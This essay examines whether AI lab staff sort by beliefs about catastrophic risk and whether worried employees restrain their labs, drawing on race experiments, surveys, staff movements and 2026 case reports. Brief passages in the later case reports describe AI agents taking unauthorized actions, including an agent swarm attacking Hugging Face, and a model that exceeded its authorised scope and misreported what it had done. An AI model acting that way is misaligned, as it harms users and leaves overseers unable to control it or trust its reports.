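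AI researchers spend years with their colleagues, which should strengthen the effect that the Colorado experiment found. But they also read papers from rival labs and often change employers, so few of them hear only one side. Scientific training encourages people to change their minds when the evidence changes, but it helps less with an event that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe. There, researchers have to argue from analogies and partial evidence, much as the Colorado participants did.

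### Racing against a rival

Experiments on racing test whether a competitor's attitude to risk affects how it races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of their choices that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

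Even at the 90% risk level, a player can gain by choosing Unsafe occasionally. Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7. A player who chose Unsafe once, against a rival who always chose Safe, would win outright with a 10% chance of losing everything, and would expect about 99 points.

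Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's taste for gambles, measured beforehand, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, the 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk. In a third condition, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, the figure was 64%.

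In an unplanned analysis, participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The effect was much smaller in the preregistered statistical model, which allows for some pairs being generally less careful than others, and it fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and even this result was significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The experiment only modestly supports the idea that a lab that falls behind will cut its precautions.

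The most useful result for the argument about sorting is that the size of the danger mattered little. Participants knew the maximum risk, but raising it from 10% to 90% reduced Unsafe choices by only about eight points. If labs behave this way, replacing an aggressive chief executive with a cautious one may affect the race less than a rival's next launch does.

But the experiment measured willingness to gamble, not disagreement about the danger, because both players always faced the same known odds. Two researchers who are equally willing to gamble can still hold very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The loss also fell only on the winner, so participants never faced a shared hazard. They played for a bonus of at most £5.

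### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models playing the companies. They also reanalysed the original human data and got almost identical results, which confirms the calculations but does not test the findings on new people. Human risk preferences again had practically no relation to Unsafe choices (correlation −0.015).

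The models differed from one another more than people's choices had differed between risk levels. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with an average of 56% for people. Individual people played in many different ways, while each model mostly kept to a few patterns. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but it reacted much less to its opponent's last move than people did.

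The researchers told models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. Changing the attitude from very cautious to very bold raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own risk preferences had not had this effect on their choices.

As AI agents do more of the work at frontier labs, how cautious the agents are may depend on the instructions managers write for them. A lab with many worried researchers could then have agents that behave as if the danger were trivial, and a lab with few could have cautious agents. The beliefs of the few people who control the instructions would matter more than they do now, and the spread of beliefs among staff would matter less.

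A separate check by Pham and colleagues gives reason for caution about these results. They tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how the state of the race would change only 22% of the time. They also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with P and Q. Which letter stood for which word should not matter to a player that understands the game, but the story around the game changed the model's choices only when P stood for Safe.

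Races with three to five models also showed no consistent effect of the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition. When GPT-5-nano had no assigned attitude, players in last place chose Unsafe more often than leaders (33% against 20%). With a bold attitude, they chose it less often than leaders (50% against 63%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this is partly because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets into the lead. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This makes it hard to tell whether being behind leads people to take risks or being careful causes them to fall behind.

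## What surveys and staff movements show

The experiments and field studies give reasons to expect sorting by risk belief, but they cannot show whether it has happened at the AI labs. No published survey appears to have asked staff at each lab how likely they think a catastrophe is and compared the answers. But researchers have surveyed the wider field, some employees have made their own estimates public, and analysts have counted moves between companies.

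### What the field believes

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, each of whom saw one of three questions about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that one question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another asked for the same probability within 100 years, and the third asked about humans failing to control advanced AI.

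*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the version of the question without a time limit, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for the version with a 100-year limit. The mean is so far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. It matters a good deal which labs employ that minority, because they are far more worried than the rest.

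The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to an earlier survey in the series put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because many people answer exactly 10%, which counts towards "at least 10%" but not towards "above 10%".

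Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes some critics' complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. A weakness that matters more for sorting is that some experts may have guessed their estimates on the spot for the survey, and such guesses are unlikely to have decided where anyone works. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

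*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Support for a slowdown doesn't necessarily reflect a high estimate of catastrophic risk, since people who agree on the probability can still disagree about what to do. A field-wide majority also doesn't show how opinion differs between labs, because the same total could come from labs that are each about evenly split or from labs that are nearly unanimous in opposite directions.

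### Labs and universities

Beliefs differ most clearly between researchers at frontier labs and those at universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics and the rest worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed more about whether it would happen soon. Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path to it through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected large obstacles.

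Participants described two causes of this divide that also appear in the models. One is selection, since "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs. The other is the influence of colleagues. Lab researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of AI improving itself, whereas one academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also generally said their colleagues shared their views.

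Field and colleagues grouped participants by type of employer and did not compare individual labs. They acknowledge that their sample was small and not random. They invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used an AI model to classify some of the answers. Still, the selection they describe could make the labs more alike. If every frontier lab recruits from the minority of researchers who expect AI to become extremely powerful, staff at rival labs may have more in common with one another than with other AI researchers.

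Researchers in labs and universities may differ little in how dangerous they think AI will be, even if they disagree about how powerful it will be. Alexander argues from the 2024 survey that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. The survey is good evidence that many academics are worried, but weaker evidence for the comparison, because there is no equivalent figure for lab staff. Tech Brew (2025) describes another survey of AI researchers that separated industry from academia on a question about training data. In industry, 25% thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, and academics sided with the public. This survey also groups people from rival companies together.

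### What lab staff said in autumn 2026

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, an unusual number of lab employees publicly gave their views on extinction. The figures in the table come from that autumn's news reports, from Alexander and from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which collected well-known estimates in 2025.

| Person | Lab | Catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|
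| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Above 10% within a decade |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic (chief executive) | 10–25% |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% |
| Elon Musk | xAI (founder) | 10–30% |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | 46% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% |
| Yann LeCun | Formerly at Meta | Below 0.01% |

Others gave no number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but called the current pace "frankly terrifying", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, describing the frontier labs as racing each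 other "kind of blindfolded". Not all of this alarm was about today's systems, since Hubinger also said the risk from present models was low, according to Common Dreams.

These statements rule out complete sorting. Unlike Ash in the example of Ash and Birch, OpenAI and the labs in the table's first three rows each have someone with a high estimate. But the statements don't show how common such views are, because the speakers chose to speak. If only 2% of a lab's 2,000 researchers were very worried, there would still be 40 people to quote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how far self-selection can distort an average. Before the event, held at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The question's wording and the date also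 differed, but people who attend an event on AI risk are plainly not typical.

Silence about risk is just as hard to interpret. The employees in the Reuters story, who had recorded videos for the AI safety group Palisade Research, said that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, public statements understate the worry inside labs, and do so more at labs where employees risk more by speaking out.

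The people who left OpenAI gave much higher estimates than the people still at labs, as Yudkowsky's comparison with evaporating atoms would predict. However, Hubinger and Nanda gave minimums, so their real estimates may be much higher. People who leave to campaign about AI risk are also asked for a number more often than people who leave for a better salary. LeCun, by contrast, is among the least worried of the field's famous researchers, so his move from Meta to his own company would have slightly raised the average estimate at Meta.

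The heads of the labs express surprisingly similar views on risk. Amodei's range of risk estimates falls entirely within Musk's, though they run rival companies. In September Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier capabilities, and Altman agreed, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks" in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by lab employees. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models in September, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one.

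Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote of AI developers in general that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This matters for how far staff can restrain a lab, because senior staff have the most influence over its decisions. The pattern may also reflect how sorting changes as a lab grows. Early recruits to a small lab with a reputation for safety probably came because of that reputation, while later ones may have come for the products or the pay.

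Most of those who spoke out work on safety. Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, Ceron Uribe works on alignment, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, said it had been his job to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Coxon was an exception, having worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Staff may therefore be sorted by belief between the safety teams and the model-building teams within each lab. That would make staff less able to restrain a lab, even one whose employees hold a mix of beliefs. In the example where a launch depends on five specialists, worried researchers have a veto only if some of them are among the five. If they all work on safety, managers can train a model without them, though managers may still need their approval to release it.

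### What a survey of each lab would need

A useful survey would put an identically worded question to a random sample of researchers at each lab. The question would have to include a deadline, which most public estimates of risk lack. The survey should also ask what respondents would do. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge by which researchers would step away from capability work for some months if enough of their peers at all frontier labs did the same. Asking respondents how many peers would be enough would measure their willingness to act, which matters for staff restraint and can't be read from a probability estimate.

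The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 60% of researchers at Birch and 45% at Ash put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a survey would need answers from about 170 people at each lab. Field and colleagues interviewed 14% of the people they approached. At that rate, a survey would have to invite more than 1,200 researchers per lab, which may be more than some labs employ. A short questionnaire would probably get a higher response rate than a 40-to-60-minute interview.

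Who replies to a survey affects its results even more than how many people reply. Suppose that 20% of researchers at both labs are very worried. At Birch, they are three times as likely to reply as their colleagues, but at Ash, where they fear for their jobs, they are only as likely to reply as anyone else. The survey would show 43% very worried at Birch and 20% at Ash, even though the true shares are the same. An outside organisation would have to run the survey and withhold results for small teams so that managers couldn't work out who had said what. Labs could help by giving it staff lists, but a lab that expected an embarrassing result might refuse.

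A single survey would not show whether staff arrived with their beliefs or picked them up from colleagues. To find out, researchers would have to question people when they joined, every year after that, and when they left. If new recruits at one lab were already less worried than new recruits at another, the difference would come from recruits' choice of lab or the labs' choice of recruits. If recruits started out alike and their beliefs diverged later, the cause would be their experience at the labs. Leavers' answers would show whether a lab was losing its most worried people or just those who could most easily find other jobs.

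### Who moves where

SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers, reported in May 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse.

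These ratios are consistent with worried researchers gathering at Anthropic, but they predate much of the recent upheaval. Anyone with two years' service by May 2025 had joined by early 2023, before the main rush into AI. Meta's figure is also a poor guide to its AI researchers, since most of its employees work on other things. xAI, founded in 2023, was too new to have a comparable figure.

The moves of 2025 and 2026 seem to fit sorting by risk belief less clearly. Meta spent heavily to recruit leading researchers for its new superintelligence group, but several soon left, some for OpenAI, as Axios reported. The chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose stated purpose is to build safe AI, left for Meta. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, another start-up, in mid-2026, saying that being a co-founder had damaged her health and that she wanted a narrower job. She reportedly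 rejoined OpenAI to work on AI that improves later AI, the prospect that most alarmed Coxon. Her move could mean that she worries less than he does or that she thinks such work needs careful people, but it may mean neither.

Researchers have many other reasons to move. Some want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, according to Axios, and others want more influence over what a lab builds. Ambitious people also want to join whichever lab seems to be winning. These motives can produce a lopsided flow between two labs whose staff hold identical views on risk. Differences in lab size can also distort the ratio of moves in each direction. If one lab has three times as many engineers as another and each loses the same share of its engineers to the other, three will move to the smaller lab for every one who moves to the larger.

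Moves that have nothing to do with belief also reduce sorting. In the earlier example, the sorted labs have 100 researchers each, with average estimates of 2.8% at Ash and 22% at Birch. If ten researchers chosen at random from each lab swap places, Ash's average rises to 4.7% and Birch's falls to 20.1%, so the gap shrinks by a fifth. The gap also shrinks if ten typical researchers leave Ash for Birch, the more cautious lab, and nobody goes back. Ash's average then stays the same while Birch's falls to 20.3%. A one-way flow would raise Birch's average only if the newcomers' average estimate was above 22%.

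The engineers Anthropic drew from its rivals could therefore have made it more or less worried, depending on who came. Amodei's concern about recruits who come for the money suggests he sees that they could make it less worried. Recruits from outside the frontier labs can dilute a lab's beliefs even faster. If Birch doubled in size by hiring people with the field's average estimate of 12.4%, its own average would fall from 22% to 17.2%. Some labs have many such recruits. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

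Retention is also hard to interpret. A lab may keep its staff because they agree with its approach, or because leaving would mean giving up valuable shares. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of avoiding disaster, and that he expected many colleagues across the industry would do the same. Some people evidently stay for reasons other than money, but nobody knows how many.

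### How strong the sorting appears to be

Sorting between the labs by risk belief is probably real but modest. The strongest evidence for it comes from Anthropic, which drew far more engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind than it lost to them, and whose staff have talked most openly about extinction. Even there, Joe Carlsmith thought he was substantially more worried than his median colleague. There is no good evidence that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how worried they are, and worried researchers still work at both. For Meta and xAI, nearly all the available evidence is the views of a few prominent people, which are weak evidence about the rest of the staff.

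On this evidence, the leading labs are closer to the mixed versions of Ash and Birch than to the sorted ones. Anthropic's main rivals still employ a minority of researchers who worry about AI risk. It is less certain whether these researchers can still influence their labs, because many of them seem to work on safety teams, and managers can listen to a safety team without letting it make the decisions.

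## Case reports of dissent inside labs

Surveys and staff counts don't show whether worried employees change what a lab does. The most direct evidence comes from a handful of disputes that became public at OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them in 2026. A single dispute can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that a lab never holds back once its worried staff have left, but it can't show what the lab would have done with different staff or how often staff get their way. The disputes that reach reporters are also unrepresentative. When a researcher quietly talks a manager out of a risky training run, nobody resigns and outsiders don't hear about it, while a company that delays a model for safety usually says so.

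### OpenAI's staff bring back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying without giving examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to all of them. Altman returned as chief executive within a week.

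The employees had about as much leverage as staff can have. They could all move to the same company, they could see how many colleagues had signed the letter, and the board could not replace them. They used this leverage to drive out the directors most concerned about safety. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter.

Many of the OpenAI employees who signed the letter supporting Sam Altman probably didn't think the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, including about the company's safety processes. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of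 staff shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might not have gone ahead without Altman. Once most employees had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out.

Sorting by risk belief can't explain the size of the majority that signed the letter. Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI almost three years earlier, but if 50 more worried employees had stayed and all of them had refused to sign, the signatories would still have made up about 85% of the staff. The loss of senior people may have mattered more. Reuters reported that the board asked Amodei to replace Altman and that he declined. If he had still been a senior manager at OpenAI, the board might have had a successor whom some of the staff would follow.

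### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). On 8 September he resigned and left the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from promoting the power of Anthropic's technology.

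Coxon wanted changes that no single lab could make. He believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. According to Calcalist, he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

He attributed the race he saw at Anthropic to a kind of fatalism, in which his colleagues assumed that no other lab would act responsibly and concluded that they had to build the technology themselves despite the risk. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, the two who backed him in public, went further. According to Nolan, Hubinger wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors,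 and that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems.

Amodei then said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo, in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), concluded that the disagreement was never about the facts. If so, the case counts against the expectation that a high estimate of catastrophe risk will slow a lab down. The man who resigned, two team leaders who stayed and the chief executive all thought the danger was serious, but they disagreed about what one company should do while its rivals kept going.

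Coxon had little leverage as a worker, since Anthropic had thousands of employees and could replace him, but his seven posts had 169 million views by 13 September. That was about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI, where he had co-led a team working on the control of superintelligence.

Within days of the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Coxon's posts may have hastened this, but Amodei gave two other reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Anthropic had also paused some of its training a week before Coxon left.

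Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, although Bengio would soon urge people like them to leave. They criticized Anthropic publicly with no reported penalty, which suggests that its employees can do so at little personal risk. But the chief executive learns nothing new from a complaint he already shares, and he faces little pressure if the people making it seem unlikely to leave. Hubinger said that Anthropic was "trying its best". Believing that is a good reason to stay, but so is holding valuable shares, and their staying doesn't show which reason mattered.

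### Anthropic drops a pledge, then delays a model

If worried staff restrain a lab, the effect should be visible at Anthropic. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The company has since grown to more than 5,000 people, and three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Hiring may have diluted its staff's beliefs about risk, as it does at Birch in the example where the cautious lab doubles in size.

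The table sets its main decisions of 2026 beside OpenAI's.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | Drops its pledge to pause training if safety falls behind | |
| August | Says its safeguards make a slowdown unnecessary, then pauses some training around the end of the month | Halts training of its latest models for two weeks |
| September | Commits to admitting outside evaluators | Scraps the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
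| October | | Dismisses three safety researchers |
| November | Delays its next model's training by at least six weeks | |

Anthropic's original safety policy required it to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. According to PC Gamer, the company instead promised to put safeguards in place and publish its safety evaluations. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry and make everyone less safe.

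Staff beliefs did not save the pledge, but it is unclear how many employees tried to save it. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February. His letter to colleagues, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, so his resignation is weak evidence of a revolt over the policy. Many worried employees may have accepted the company's argument, since Coxon heard the same argument from his colleagues.

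OpenAI paused before Anthropic did in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work on models after finding that its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its old work. Both pauses followed trouble with the models, but Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry also credited July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which more than 1,300 lab employees signed and both companies endorsed within hours.

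Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pretraining its next model from that month to January looks more like voluntary restraint. The company said it could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, but Anthropic hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought parts of them were overblown.

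The delay is small relative to the whole race. In Gan's scenario, the gap between three racing labs and three labs under a common limit is 51 months, and six weeks is less than 3% of that. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right that the delay sets Anthropic back substantially, but it can still give everyone else very little extra time. The staff transfers may matter more. A hundred people are only about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but they come from the teams that build its models and bring that knowledge to safety work.

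Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) proposed other explanations for the pause. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a set of models and would have moved its computing power to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it. That reply assumes that staff act as a check on the lab, which is most convincing at a lab with many worried employees. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems that autumn, and suggested that Anthropic might have become less afraid of Chinese competitors. Either would have given Anthropic less reason to worry about falling behind during a pause.

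The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's business. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. Anthropic was also under attack from an outside coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, which had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people had protested at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Coxon was one of the speakers.

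Staff pressure may have contributed to the delay, but no published account describes employees demanding it or threatening to quit if it didn't happen. The effect of such pressure is hard to identify at Anthropic because its chief executive also puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If the company makes a cautious decision, outsiders can't tell whether the staff persuaded him or he would have made the same decision with a less worried workforce.

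### Zarkesh's letter and Anthropic's case for racing

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit in late summer 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) explains how a lab full of sincere, worried people can end up racing. People who think their lab is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Each compromise on safety then becomes easier to defend, because falling behind would give the lead to someone worse. The letter describes a very high bar for any decision that might put Anthropic behind.

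According to Zarkesh, the company's leaders were at first unsure whether to do capability research at all. They then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh counts the pause commitment among the policies the company gave up because of competition.

The reasoning resembles the benevolent preemption in David Tan's model, but Zarkesh adds that Anthropic's leaders have an incentive to keep thinking badly of Altman and OpenAI, because thinking better of them would make Anthropic's speed harder to justify. Employees face the same pressure personally. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work done for altruistic reasons might have made the world worse, and says the extent of this motivated reasoning became clear only after leaving. This is close to the denial that Bénabou's model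 would allow at Birch.

A rough calculation shows what the argument turns on. One of StanislavKrym's readers suggested, as an illustration, an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if another lab does. Suppose three labs are equally likely to be first. If Anthropic races, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67%. If it drops out, the chance is 60%. Racing is therefore worth nearly 7 points, and three further assumptions change that figure:

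| Change to the example | If Anthropic races | If it drops out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 60% |
| Rivals are more careful than Anthropic thinks (70%) | 73% | 70% |
| Anthropic's presence makes everyone race harder, which costs 8 points whoever wins | 59% | 60% |
| Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful (65%) | 70% | 60% |

In the letter, Zarkesh argues for the middle two changes. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, helping Chinese companies that train on its models' outputs, and putting competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google. Zarkesh also writes that competitors have come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic's case depends on the last row.

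Amodei set out that case four days after the letter's original date, though he did not frame it as a reply to Zarkesh. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the company's "Race to the Top" strategy means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In recruitment, for example, when a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

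If that works, sorting puts pressure on aggressive labs, since every worried researcher who chooses Birch sends Ash a signal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates may cite the practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. The pressure also works only on a lab that wants those recruits, and Ash might not want them if it could fill its posts with people who don't care about the practice.

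Amodei concedes that Anthropic can raise other labs' standards to some extent from behind, and that leading does so more strongly but also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it doesn't need to spur its rivals on by fighting for first. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because its benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and that it has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

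Zarkesh gives Anthropic much credit for its recent sacrifices, including the delayed training run and the moves to safety work. These fit badly with the idea that the company will never risk its position, though they came after rivals had also slowed down. Both people who give up a job and people who stay have a motive to conclude that they chose correctly. After leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, whose opinions differ from those at Anthropic but are not neutral.

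The letter suggests that researchers also sort by how much they trust a lab, which catastrophe estimates don't capture. Researchers who trust Anthropic more than its rivals join and stay, while those who lose that trust leave, as Zarkesh did. Yudkowsky's arithmetic of departures would then apply to the staff's confidence in Anthropic. Even if their average catastrophe estimate never changed, those who remained would be increasingly sure that Anthropic should lead the AI race.

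### OpenAI scraps Astra 6.1

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. It had by then lost Anthropic's founders, followed by Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leike (who joined Anthropic). If sorting weakens a lab's restraint, these departures should have made OpenAI less able to stop itself.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it kept within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). These faults were especially serious because OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling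 tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

The decision was expensive. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI had already put its largest reinforcement-learning run on hold and expanded its monitoring of models, which added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored systems. OpenAI also says it delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards.

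Together these steps show that a lab can still restrain itself after losing many of its safety staff, though possibly less than if they had stayed. OpenAI also never lost all of them. Jain's department ran the tests, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had publicly called for "extreme caution". Researchers may also continue to restrain a lab after they leave, because a test they designed can still stop a launch if managers keep using it.

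A lab has commercial reasons to hold back a model like this, because customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or does things they never authorised. The safety team and the product team might therefore have reached the same verdict. A model that was pleasant to use but dangerous in ways customers didn't notice would be a harder test of staff restraint. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a marketing trick, but thought that explanation unlikely because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

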